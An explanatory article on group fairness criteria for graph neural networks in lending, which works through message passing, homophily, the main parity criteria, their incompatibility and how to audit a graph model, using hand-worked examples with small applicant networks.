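# Group fairness criteria for graph neural networks and how they differ from fairness in tabular models

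## What a graph neural network adds to a tabular classifier

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about members of a network using their own data and their connections to each other. Group fairness criteria are statistical tests of whether a model treats groups of people, such as men and women, alike. Researchers wrote most of these criteria for tabular models, which judge each person's record separately. Because a graph neural network also uses the connections between people, much of the usual process for checking a tabular model for fairness needs to be reconsidered.

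For example, a lender predicting which applicants will repay can also use data on which of them are in contact with one another. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) describes how the start-up Lenddo reportedly scored people partly by who their online friends were and by information about those friends. *NetDP* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that among users of Ant Financial, the Chinese payments company, those with five or more defaulting contacts had a default rate almost 800% higher than those with none. New users had little credit history but still averaged more than 40 contacts, which is much of the commercial appeal of contact data.

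Under the EU's consumer credit directive, social networks do not count as an external source for assessing creditworthiness, according to the European Parliament's summary. Member states had to apply the rules by 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Lenders can still process data on a person's financial situation, so they may be allowed to use a network of money transfers.

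### Five applicants

A graph consists of nodes and edges. In the lender's graph, each applicant is a node and each contact between two applicants is an edge. Every node has features, which are the recorded facts a model can take as input, and a label, which is the outcome the lender wants to predict. Node classification means predicting the label of each node. The sensitive attribute is the feature, such as gender or race, that defines the groups being compared.

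| Applicant | Group | Bills paid on time (last 10) | Debt (months of income) | Contacts | Will repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 6 | 2 | Ben, Chloe | yes |
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 1 | Ana, Chloe | yes |
| Chloe | 1 | 9 | 0 | Ana, Ben, David | yes |
| David | 2 | 3 | 10 | Chloe, Eva | no |
| Eva | 2 | 6 | 2 | David | yes |

A tabular model computes a prediction as f(own features). Ana and Eva have the same features, so any such model must give them the same score. A graph neural network computes f(own features, neighbours' features, edges), where a node's neighbours are the nodes that share an edge with it. The inputs for Ana now include Ben's and Chloe's records, and the inputs for Eva include David's.

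Neither model in this example takes the group as an input, but real systems sometimes use such information. *Financial Default Prediction via Motif-preserving Graph Neural Network with Curriculum Learning* (2024) describes a default predictor whose inputs include users' demographics and their login, trade and transfer behaviour.

### One layer by hand

A graph neural network combines each node's data with its neighbours' in a step called message passing, or aggregation. The term "message passing" comes from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), which described at least eight existing models as versions of the same process. Each node collects messages from its neighbours and then updates its representation, the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model.

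*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the standard example, the graph convolutional network (GCN). A GCN layer takes a weighted average over each node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights, and applies a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The arithmetic is easiest with a plain average, which differs from the GCN's only in how it scales the terms. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) uses this variant.

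Start with Ana. Her average covers herself, Ben and Chloe:

- bills paid: (6 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 8
- debt: (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1

Suppose the weights, which training would normally find, are +1 for bills paid and −1 for debt, chosen here for convenience. Ana's result is 8 − 1 = 7, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Eva's average covers only herself and David, which gives 4.5 for bills paid and 6 for debt. Her result is −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so Ana and Eva have scores of 7 and 0 even though their records are identical.

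The standard GCN divides each neighbour's contribution by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two nodes' neighbour counts, each including the node itself. Chloe has more contacts than Ben, so she counts for slightly less in Ana's average. This scaling lowers Ana's score from 7 to 6.6 and leaves Eva's at 0.

A second layer repeats the procedure on the first layer's output. With a weight of 1 for simplicity, Ana's new score is the average of her own 7, Ben's 7 and Chloe's 3.5, or about 5.8. Chloe's 3.5 depends partly on David's record, so David now affects Ana's score although they have no contact. If he cut his debt from 10 months of income to 6, Ana's score would rise from 5.8 to 6.2. Eva is three steps away from Ana, so her record would affect Ana's score only if there were a third layer.

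| Applicant | Own record only | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Chloe | 9 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| David | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Eva | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 3, the model without edges gets all five applicants right. The two-layer graph model refuses Eva, who would have repaid. It also ranks her below David, because Chloe's record raises his average and his record lowers hers. The example exaggerates the problem, since a trained model would adjust its weights, but part of it comes from the model's design. Kipf and Welling note that their layer treats a node's own record as no more important than a neighbour's, and suggest a tunable parameter to change the balance. Hamilton and colleagues keep the node's own representation separate from the neighbourhood average in their other variants, and report that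 this significantly improves performance.

Most graph neural networks stop after a few layers. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three. *EWS-GCN* (Sukharev, Shumovskaia and colleagues, 2020) scored a large European bank's clients from the money transfers between them, using each client's neighbours and their neighbours. The clients had close to a hundred contacts each on average, so the neighbourhood quickly outgrows the computer's memory as layers are added.

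### When neighbours help

The usual way to measure what the edges contribute is to compare the graph model with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores the edges, on the same data. Kipf and Welling did this with three networks of scientific papers, where the edges are citations and the label is a paper's topic. Their MLP does the same calculation as their graph model but without averaging over neighboring papers. Accuracy rose from 55.1% with the MLP to 81.5% with the graph model on Cora, from 46.5% to 70.3% on Citeseer, and from 71.4% to 79.0% on Pubmed.

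Graph neural networks show more modest gains on credit data. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) compares them with gradient-boosted trees, a strong tabular method, on a graph of over 31 million nodes. The graph models alone added little, and the best results came from feeding the graph model's representations into the tabular model. The graph's edges join borrowers to records such as instalment payments and card balances, so the study is weak evidence about the value of data on friends and contacts. Sukharev and colleagues used edges that join people and found a significant improvement over models that used only the applicant's own transactions.

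Whether averaging helps depends largely on homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to connect. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, define two versions. Label homophily is the share of edges that join nodes with the same true label, and sensitive homophily is the share that join nodes of the same group. The lender's graph has five edges:

- Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe and Ben–Chloe join people of the same group who will all repay.
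- Chloe–David joins different groups and different labels.
- David–Eva joins two people of the same group with different labels.

Label homophily is therefore 3/5, or 60%, and sensitive homophily is 4/5, or 80%.

High label homophily makes a neighbour's record good evidence about a person's outcome. When it is low, as Jiang and colleagues explain, neighbours with other labels distort the average, and a graph model may not beat an MLP. When sensitive homophily is high, most of a person's contacts share that person's group, so the average carries information about the group even if the model never receives the sensitive attribute. *FairProp* (2026) describes this as one way representations become highly correlated with race, gender or age. In the networks that Jiang and colleagues studied, sensitive homophily was 95.30% and 95.06% for two samples from the social network Pokec, and 72.37% for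 a network of basketball players.

These percentages need a baseline, because a large group will have many internal edges by chance. In the lender's graph, group 1 has seven of the ten edge ends. Joining the ends at random would give about 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% same-group edges, so the observed 80% is only 22 points above chance. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) lists the assortativity coefficient, which corrects for this baseline. It divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, here 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

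### Old applicants and new ones

A lender can use a graph model transductively, meaning that the people whose labels it wants to predict are already in the graph during training, though their labels are not. Kipf and Welling trained this way on Cora, using the labels of 140 papers but the features and citations of all 2,708. Ordinary tabular classifiers don't use unlabelled rows, but in a graph model an unlabelled applicant's record goes into the averages of labelled neighbours and so affects the weights the model learns.

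In inductive use, the lender applies the trained model to new people or to a new graph. Hamilton and colleagues designed their method for this because services such as Reddit constantly gain new posts. Credit scoring usually requires inductive use too. Sukharev and colleagues trained on 500,000 loan applications and tested on 50,000 later ones from other clients, with a three-month gap between the training and test periods.

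New applicants can also change the scores of people already in the graph. Suppose Farid applies, with nine bills paid, no debt, and Eva as his only contact. Eva's two-layer score rises from 1.0 to 3.5, and the lender now approves her, though neither her record nor the model has changed. With a tabular model, a new application does not change anyone else's score.

### What group fairness asks

Group fairness asks that a model not systematically treat the members of one group worse than those of another. To check this, a lender might compare the share of applicants it approves in each group, or the share of reliable borrowers it approves. Different choices of rate can conflict. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why certain attributes receive attention. The law protects some, such as race and gender, and people often do not want to disclose others,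 such as age. The demand for fairness is strongest where decisions change lives, as in lending or criminal justice. Wei and colleagues point out that credit affects whether someone can buy a house, start a business or pay for higher education, so unequal access to it contributes to wider inequality.

### What changes when records have links

In a graph neural network, one person's prediction depends on other people's data. Wei and colleagues prove a version of this in a mathematical model of lending, where two consumers with identical financial histories can receive different scores because of their contacts. When people in the model can respond to the scoring, some avoid contacts with low scores, and people with poor credit have reason to avoid one another. A tabular model does not give applicants this incentive.

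The records are also not independent. Fairness research usually assumes independent and identically distributed data, where each record is a separate draw from the same source. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, argue that a graph violates both parts of this assumption, because knowing about one person gives information about their contacts, and people differ in how they connect. Ana and Ben illustrate the first part. Their own records differ, but they have the same circle, so the graph model gives them the same score, and a mistake in Chloe's file would shift both scores. A hundred refusals in one close community are therefore weaker evidence about a model than a hundred refusals of unconnected people.

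Finally, a person's position in the network affects how accurate their prediction is. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, prove that nodes with many neighbours tend to have a lower probability of misclassification, and find supporting evidence in eight real networks. Intuitively, an average over more neighbours is less noisy. In their simplified one-layer model, the guarantee against error improves with d/(d + 1), where d is the number of neighbours. This is 1/2 for Eva, who has one contact, and 3/4 for Chloe, who has three. The proof assumes that the model favours the right class on average, and it gives only an upper limit on the probability of error, so some well-connected people will still be misclassified.

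The labels of a node's neighbours matter as well as their number. Local homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node. It is 1 for Ana and 0 for Eva. In *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tested six graph models and an MLP on five datasets and found that nodes with high local homophily tended to be easier to classify, even where such nodes were rare. On the two datasets where neighbours mostly had the same label, the MLP beat every graph model on the nodes with the lowest local homophily. None of the five datasets is a network of loan applicants, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But Eva is at a disadvantage in both the number and the labels of her neighbours, and if one group contains many more applicants like her, the graph model can classify that group less accurately even when its members' own records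 are just as good.

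## Choosing a group fairness criterion

A group fairness criterion requires one rate, such as the share of applicants a lender approves, to be the same in every group. The common criteria differ only in which rate they use. The choice matters because a lender cannot equalise all these rates at once when the groups repay at different rates.

Suppose the lender's network has grown to 200 applicants, 100 in each group. In group 1, 60 people will repay, and in group 2, 30 will, so the groups' base rates (the share of people who will repay) are 60% and 30%. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the people who will repay and 20% of those who will not. The example treats these counts as exact, though real counts from so few people would vary by chance.

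| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay, approved (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
| Will repay, refused (false negatives) | 12 | 6 |
| Will not repay, approved (false positives) | 8 | 14 |
| Will not repay, refused (true negatives) | 32 | 56 |
| All approved | 56 | 38 |

### Five criteria

Each node has a true label y, a predicted label ŷ and a group s. P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) is the share of nodes in group 1 that the model predicts positive, which here means approved. Further conditions after the bar restrict which nodes are counted, so P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) is the share approved among members of group 1 who will repay.

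Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 2). Its gap measure, ΔDP, is the absolute difference between the two sides, which in the example is 56% − 38% = 18 points. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formally defined the criterion in *Fairness Through Awareness*, mainly to argue that it was not enough, though they saw merits in it. When it holds, a person's outcome reveals nothing about their group, even if the model infers the group from other features. It also needs no true labels, which is one reason many legal and professional frameworks use it, according to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. Some legal tests compare the two shares as a ratio, and the "80% rule" treats a ratio of 0.8 or less as a warning sign. In the example, the ratio is 38/56, or 0.68.

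The main objection to demographic parity is that it ignores whether the applicants who get loans are qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has little training data on one group. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting that group later. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A lender that approved exactly the people who will repay would have a ΔDP of 30 points.

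Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that a perfect classifier always satisfies. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 2), so that people who will repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. In the example the rates are 48/60 and 24/30, both 80%, so the gap between them, ΔEO, is zero. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity where false negatives matter more than false positives. The criterion does not constrain how the model treats people who will not repay.

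Equalised odds adds that limit by requiring P(ŷ = 1 | y, s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, s = 2) for both y = 1 and y = 0, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The gap is the larger of the two differences in rates between the groups. The example meets this criterion exactly, since the false positive rates are 8/40 and 14/70, both 20%. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds stops a model from doing well only on the majority, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data on everyone else.

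Predictive parity requires equal precision, P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = 1) = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = 2), so that an approved applicant is equally likely to repay whichever group they come from. The example does not meet this criterion, since precision is 48/56 = 0.86 in group 1 and 24/38 = 0.63 in group 2, a gap of 23 points. A loan officer who noticed this would have a reason to distrust approvals from group 2. But a lender can satisfy predictive parity while refusing most of the reliable people in one group, because precision counts only approved applicants.

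Accuracy parity requires the share of correct predictions, P(ŷ = y | s), to be equal across groups. The share is 80% in both groups here. This criterion is easy to explain, but it combines mistakes that have very different effects. Suppose a model approved all 60 reliable applicants and 20 unreliable ones in group 1, but only 10 of the 30 reliable applicants and no unreliable ones in group 2. It would make 20 mistakes in each group and satisfy accuracy parity. All the mistakes in group 1 would be loans to people who will not repay, while all those in group 2 would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

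These names are not standard. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, criticised the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists five other names for demographic parity. Textbooks often group the criteria into independence (demographic parity), separation (equalised odds) and sufficiency (predictive parity and related criteria).

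### Why they cannot all hold

The share of a group that a model approves is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If equalised odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

ΔDP = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

In the example, ΔDP is 30 points × 0.6 = 18 points. When base rates are unequal, a model that satisfies equalised odds can reach a ΔDP of zero only if its TPR equals its FPR. It then approves reliable and unreliable people equally often, as random guessing would.

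Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. The bank preselects 30% of each group, and the true and false positive rates are also 30% in both groups. This satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, but the preselected applicants are no more likely to repay on time than the applicants as a whole.

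A second identity ties precision to the error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes it as

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.

The factor p / (1 − p) is 1.5 for group 1 and 0.43 for group 2, so if the groups had the same precision and TPR, the FPR in group 1 would have to be 3.5 times that in group 2. To match group 1's precision of 0.86 while still approving 24 reliable people in group 2, the model could approve only 4 of that group's 70 unreliable people. The FPR would then be 6% in group 2, compared with 20% in group 1.

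An imperfect model can satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds if it never approves anyone who will not repay. Its precision is then 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups, even if it refuses some reliable people. For example, a model that approved 48 reliable applicants in group 1, 24 in group 2 and nobody else would satisfy both criteria. It would still fail demographic parity, because its ΔDP would be 24 points.

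The table below compares five classifiers on the same 200 people. All figures are gaps in percentage points. "Equal precision" is the model that approves 24 reliable and 4 unreliable people in group 2. "Equal approvals" approves 24 reliable and 32 unreliable people in group 2, which makes 56 approvals in each group. Both treat group 1 exactly as the original model does.

| Classifier | Approval rate (ΔDP) | True positive rate (ΔEO) | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
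|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Equal precision | 28 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal approvals | 0 | 0 | 26 | 43 | 18 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No row can have zeros throughout, because the groups have different base rates. A model that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds must accept people at the same rate whatever their group or true label. Its precision in each group then equals that group's base rate, so precision differs between the groups. The only exception is a model that refuses everyone, for which precision is undefined.

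Lecture notes from the University of Toronto say that a model generally cannot satisfy more than one criterion at once when base rates differ, but the original model satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity. Accuracy parity holds because the model misclassifies 20% of both reliable and unreliable people. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40% in both groups, equalised odds would still hold, but accuracy would be 78% in group 1 and 69% in group 2.

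*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the debate over these conflicts to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers showed that several definitions of fairness were incompatible. The debate returned in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races.

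Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. An earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. Together these figures imply a precision of about 0.62 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants, so predictive parity roughly held, but equalised odds was far from satisfied. With those base rates, a tool that satisfied predictive parity could not also have satisfied equalised odds unless it made no false positives.

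### Scores instead of decisions

Many lenders use a score rather than a yes or no. A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the repayment rate in each group, so that 70% of the people in either group who score 0.7 repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration conflicts with a version of equalised odds for scores. This version requires both groups to have the same average score among people who will repay, and also among people who will not.

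If scores are calibrated, a group's scores must add up to its number of repayers. So if p is the group's repayment rate, a is the average score of its repayers and b is the average score of its non-repayers, then p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which rearranges to b = p / (1 − p) × (1 − a). For group 1 this means b = 1.5 × (1 − a), and for group 2 it means b = 0.43 × (1 − a). The same a and b can satisfy both equations only if a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then it must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal.

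Calibration can produce a large equal opportunity gap even when the lender treats everyone with the same score alike. Suppose every applicant has a calibrated score of either 0.9 or 0.15, and the lender approves those with 0.9. In group 1, 60 people have the high score, of whom 54 would repay, and 40 have the low score, of whom 6 would repay. In group 2, 20 people have the high score, of whom 18 would repay, and 80 have the low score, of whom 12 would repay. The base rates are 60% and 30% as before, and precision is 0.9 in both groups. But the lender approves 54 of the 60 people who would repay in group 1 and only 18 of the 30 in group 2, a ΔEO of 30 points. Critics of equalised odds call this problem infra-marginality, meaning that error rates depend on how many people in each group have clear-cut cases as well as on how the lender treats them. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness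 criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, accept this criticism and conclude that equalised odds is "ultimately misleading".

That conclusion seems too strong for a graph model, because the objection works best when the scores use the available evidence equally well for both groups. If message passing mixes the records of reliable people in group 2 with those of unreliable neighbours, the reliable people's scores fall towards the group's average. The scores can still be calibrated, since calibration only requires that they be right on average. The lower true positive rate would then come from the model, and an equal opportunity test would correctly flag it.

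Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity either. With a cut-off of 0.5, if everyone approved in group 1 has a score of 0.9 and everyone approved in group 2 has a score of 0.6, precision will be 0.9 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that this happens even when the scores are people's true probabilities.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

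Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a criterion, and mathematics alone does not determine the choice. A lender can instead ask who is harmed by each kind of mistake. If the main harm is that reliable people cannot get credit, equal opportunity addresses it. If loans to people who cannot repay also hurt the borrowers, through debt and damaged credit records, the false positive rate matters too and equalised odds is the better choice. Predictive parity matters most when a person reads the model's output and needs it to mean the same thing for every group. Demographic parity suits decisions such as hiring or admissions, where, as Chouldechova notes, law or policy may call for equal proportions.

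The choice also depends on whether a positive prediction helps or harms. In lending it brings a loan, but with COMPAS it can bring a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by the gap in false positive rates times the range of penalties. With a range from zero to 12 months and the COMPAS gap of 22 percentage points, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. Comparing true positive rates would not reveal this harm.

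### More than two groups or outcomes

When there are more than two groups, a single fairness score has to combine the gaps between them. Dong and colleagues describe two ways to do this for demographic parity: the largest gap between any two groups, and the variance of the approval rates across groups. A model can improve on one measure but not the other. Suppose three groups have approval rates of 56%, 47% and 38%. The largest gap is 18 points and the variance is 54. If the middle group's rate falls to 38%, the largest gap is still 18 points, but the variance rises to 72. For equalised odds, researchers usually take the largest true positive gap and the largest false positive gap between any two groups, and report the larger of the two.

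A lender can treat several sensitive attributes as one by making a group for every combination. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, points out that this is always formally possible but does not capture the particular disadvantages of belonging to several groups at once. Combining attributes also increases the number of comparisons, since two genders and five age bands give ten groups and 45 pairs.

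Dwork and colleagues define statistical parity for any set of outcomes, so it also applies when a model chooses among more than two. The gap between two groups is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share receiving each outcome. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of group 1, offers 20% a small loan and offers 40% a full loan, while the shares in group 2 are 60%, 20% and 20%. The gap is (20 + 0 + 20) / 2 = 20 percentage points. Equalised odds also extends to any number of labels, because Hardt and colleagues define it as the prediction being independent of the group once the true label is known. With three labels, this means comparing nine rates between each pair of groups.

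Age and income are continuous, and cutting them into two groups discards information. Dong and colleagues describe generalised demographic parity, which compares the average prediction at each value of the attribute with the overall average, and then averages the absolute differences over the population:

ΔGDP = ∫ |E[ŷ | s] − E[ŷ]| f(s) ds,

where f(s) is the density of people at value s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If people are spread evenly over this scale and the approval rate rises steadily from 40% to 60%, ΔGDP is 5 points. Splitting the same people at the midpoint gives approval rates of 45% and 55% and a ΔDP of 10 points. The two measures are on different scales, so it would be a mistake to compare a ΔGDP from one paper with a ΔDP from another.

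### The same formulas on a graph

All of these formulas apply to nodes unchanged, because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, label and group, and a node classifier gives one prediction per node just as a tabular model gives one per row. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. In the earlier example with five applicants, the model without edges approved everyone except David. It approved 100% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, so ΔDP was 50 points. ΔEO was zero because the model approved everyone who would repay. The two-layer graph model also refused Eva, which raised both ΔDP and ΔEO to 100 points. The equalised odds gap is undefined for both models because everyone in group 1 will repay, which leaves that group without a false positive rate.

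The graph model refused Eva because of David's record, but the formulas do not use the edges, so they would give the same result if it had refused her because of her own. Dong and colleagues make a similar point about the network as a whole. Criteria written for independent records cannot detect whether the same people are connected in a balanced way or mostly within their own groups. Hardt and colleagues had already proved a general version of this limit, showing that cases whose fairness people would intuitively judge differently can have identical statistics. Baer and colleagues add that many intuitions about fairness concern what information a model used, which an oblivious test does not examine.

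Adding more criteria of the same kind does not solve this. Smola and Smola prove that if the data of two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. Unlike the older impossibility results, this holds even when base rates are equal. In a graph, groups can differ in their connections as well as their features. Some researchers have therefore proposed criteria that take a node's neighbours into account, but using these requires first deciding whether neighbours should matter for fairness.

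Group fairness formulas include edges when the model's task is to predict them, as when a social network suggests contacts. Dong and colleagues describe a version of demographic parity that compares the average predicted probability of a link across pairs of groups. With two groups, a pair of nodes can be two members of group 1, two members of group 2, or one of each.

### What the symbol ΔEO leaves out

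Papers on fair graph neural networks commonly report accuracy, ΔDP (often written ΔSP) and ΔEO, but the meaning of ΔEO is not always clear. Dong and colleagues use it for equal opportunity, measured as the gap in true positive rates. *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has a section headed "Equalized Odds" that describes equal true and false positive rates, but its formula covers only the true positive rate. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) correctly calls its measure equality of opportunity, but it too reports only accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO, leaving out the false positive rates that equalised odds also compares.

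This omission matters because ΔEO is zero for all five classifiers in the table, including the coin toss and the perfect classifier. Adding ΔDP helps, but it gives better scores to the wrong classifiers. The "equal approvals" model scores zero on both measures, although its false positive rate is 46% in group 2 and 20% in group 1. It approves loans for 32 people in group 2 who will not repay, compared with 8 in group 1.

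In general, if r is the approval rate, p is a group's base rate, and both ΔDP and ΔEO are zero, the false positive rate in each group is TPR − (TPR − r) / (1 − p). When base rates differ, this can be the same in both groups only if TPR equals r, which makes the model no better than a coin toss. So a graph method that brings ΔDP and ΔEO to zero and still predicts better than chance has a higher false positive rate in the group with the lower base rate. The drop in overall accuracy, from 80% for the original model to 71% for the "equal approvals" model, gives some warning but does not show which group bears the extra mistakes.

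What ΔEO measures also depends on which label counts as positive. Hardt and colleagues assume that the positive label is the advantageous one, such as repaying a loan. In Credit, one of the five datasets that Lu and colleagues use, the model predicts default on credit card payments, and age is the sensitive attribute. If default is the positive label, ΔEO compares the share of defaulters that the model catches in each age group. Flagging a reliable customer is then a false positive, and neither ΔEO nor accuracy would show whether this happens more often to the young than to the old. In another of the datasets, drawn from the social network Pokec, the label is a user's field of work, and neither value is clearly an advantage.

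Lu and colleagues also convert multi-class labels to binary ones by merging the first two classes into one and the rest into the other, which they describe as common practice. Merging can hide a disparity completely. If a model put every woman in the first occupation and every man in the second, ΔDP after merging would be zero.

### When the labels reflect the network

Every criterion except demographic parity uses the true label, which may be inaccurate. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on past loan data that favoured people from richer communities, which learns to refuse creditworthy applicants from poorer ones. Bargh and colleagues stress that equalised odds needs reliable labels, which are not always available, and *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends demographic parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the label unreliable.

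Some labelling errors in a network are easy for a graph model to copy. Suppose the labels come from loan officers' past judgements, and the officers marked ten reliable members of group 2 as bad risks because their contacts had defaulted. The records show that 30 people in group 2 would repay, but the true number is 40. The labels for group 1 are correct, and both models below approve 80% of the reliable people and 20% of the unreliable people in that group.

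The graph model can use the contacts' records, so it learns the officers' habit and approves only 2 of the ten, along with 24 of the 30 recorded repayers and 12 of the 60 people who really will not repay. On the recorded labels, its true positive rate in group 2 is 24/30, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 14/70, or 20%, so equalised odds appears to hold exactly. But it approves only 26 of the 40 reliable people in group 2, or 65%, compared with 80% in group 1.

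A tabular model judges the ten by their own records, which look like those of other reliable people, and approves 8 of them. Its other decisions match the graph model's. It therefore approves 32 of the 40 reliable people and 12 of the 60 unreliable ones, which satisfies equalised odds. Under the recorded labels, however, the 8 approvals count as false positives. This raises the model's measured false positive rate in group 2 to 20/70, or 29%, and produces a gap of 9 percentage points. A lender that relied on the recorded labels would choose the graph model as fairer.

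ΔDP uses no labels. It happens to rank these two models correctly, at 18 points for the graph model and 12 for the tabular one, but that doesn't make it trustworthy in general. A model that approved exactly the reliable people would have a ΔDP of 20 points, worse than either.

Even accurate labels can reflect the network. Someone whose friends are all short of money may default because they have nobody to borrow from in a bad month. Equalised odds allows the resulting difference in base rates to affect approval rates, while demographic parity does not. The choice between them depends on what the lender thinks it owes people for disadvantages it did not cause, which cannot be calculated from the graph. Before relying on equalised odds, though, a lender can at least find out who assigned the labels and whether they considered the applicant's contacts.

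## Measuring the gap when people are connected

To measure a fairness gap, an auditor first chooses whom to score, chooses which graph the model will use to predict, and finds out people's groups and labels. The auditor then computes each group's rates and estimates how much they could vary by chance. An audit of a tabular model follows the same steps, except that there is no graph to choose. The links between people affect almost every step.

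| Step | Tabular model | Graph model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to score | Sample records the model did not train on | The same, but give the model each person's neighbours too |
| Fix the graph | Not needed | Use the edges that the lender's real system will have |
| Find groups and labels | Some records lack them | Whole parts of the network may lack them |
| Compute the rates | Count within each group | The same |
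| Estimate the uncertainty | Treat records as independent | Allow for similar predictions among connected people |

### Whom to score

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to define the target population first. For a lender, this could be everyone who applies for a loan in the area it serves. In a tabular dataset each row is usually a member of that population, but a graph may also contain people who never applied, such as an applicant's contacts. These people must stay in the graph because their records affect the applicants' predictions, but the approval rates should not include them because the lender makes no decision about them.

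Models usually predict better for people whose labels they trained on, so the auditor leaves those people out when calculating the rates but keeps them in the graph as neighbours. Keeping training and test data apart is harder in a network than in a table. *Network Report* (2022) describes an inductive task in which close to 5% of the nodes were duplicates that appeared in both the training and test data.

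Isolated nodes, which have no neighbours, are easy to drop by accident because some software builds a graph from its list of edges. In the lender's example, each group has 100 applicants, and the model approves 56 in group 1 and 38 in group 2. Suppose ten members of group 2 have no contacts and the model approves eight of them. Dropping these ten lowers group 2's approval rate from 38% to 33% and raises ΔDP from 18 points to 23.

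A lender whose graph has millions of nodes may want to audit only a sample. Any random sample of rows works for a tabular model, but for a graph model the auditor should sample the people to score and still give the model each person's full neighbourhood, out to two steps if the model has two layers. If the auditor keeps a random 10% of the nodes and only the edges among them, someone with 40 contacts is left with about four, and the audit tests predictions the real system would not make.

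### Which edges the model sees

One missing edge can change the result. Suppose an auditor tests the two-layer model on the five applicants from earlier, with David in the training data and Eva in the test data. To keep the two sets apart, the auditor deletes the edge between David and Eva. Eva's average now covers only her own record, so her score rises from 1.0 to 4 and the model approves her. ΔDP falls from 100 points to 50, and ΔEO falls from 100 to zero. But the lender's real system has the edge, so it still refuses her.

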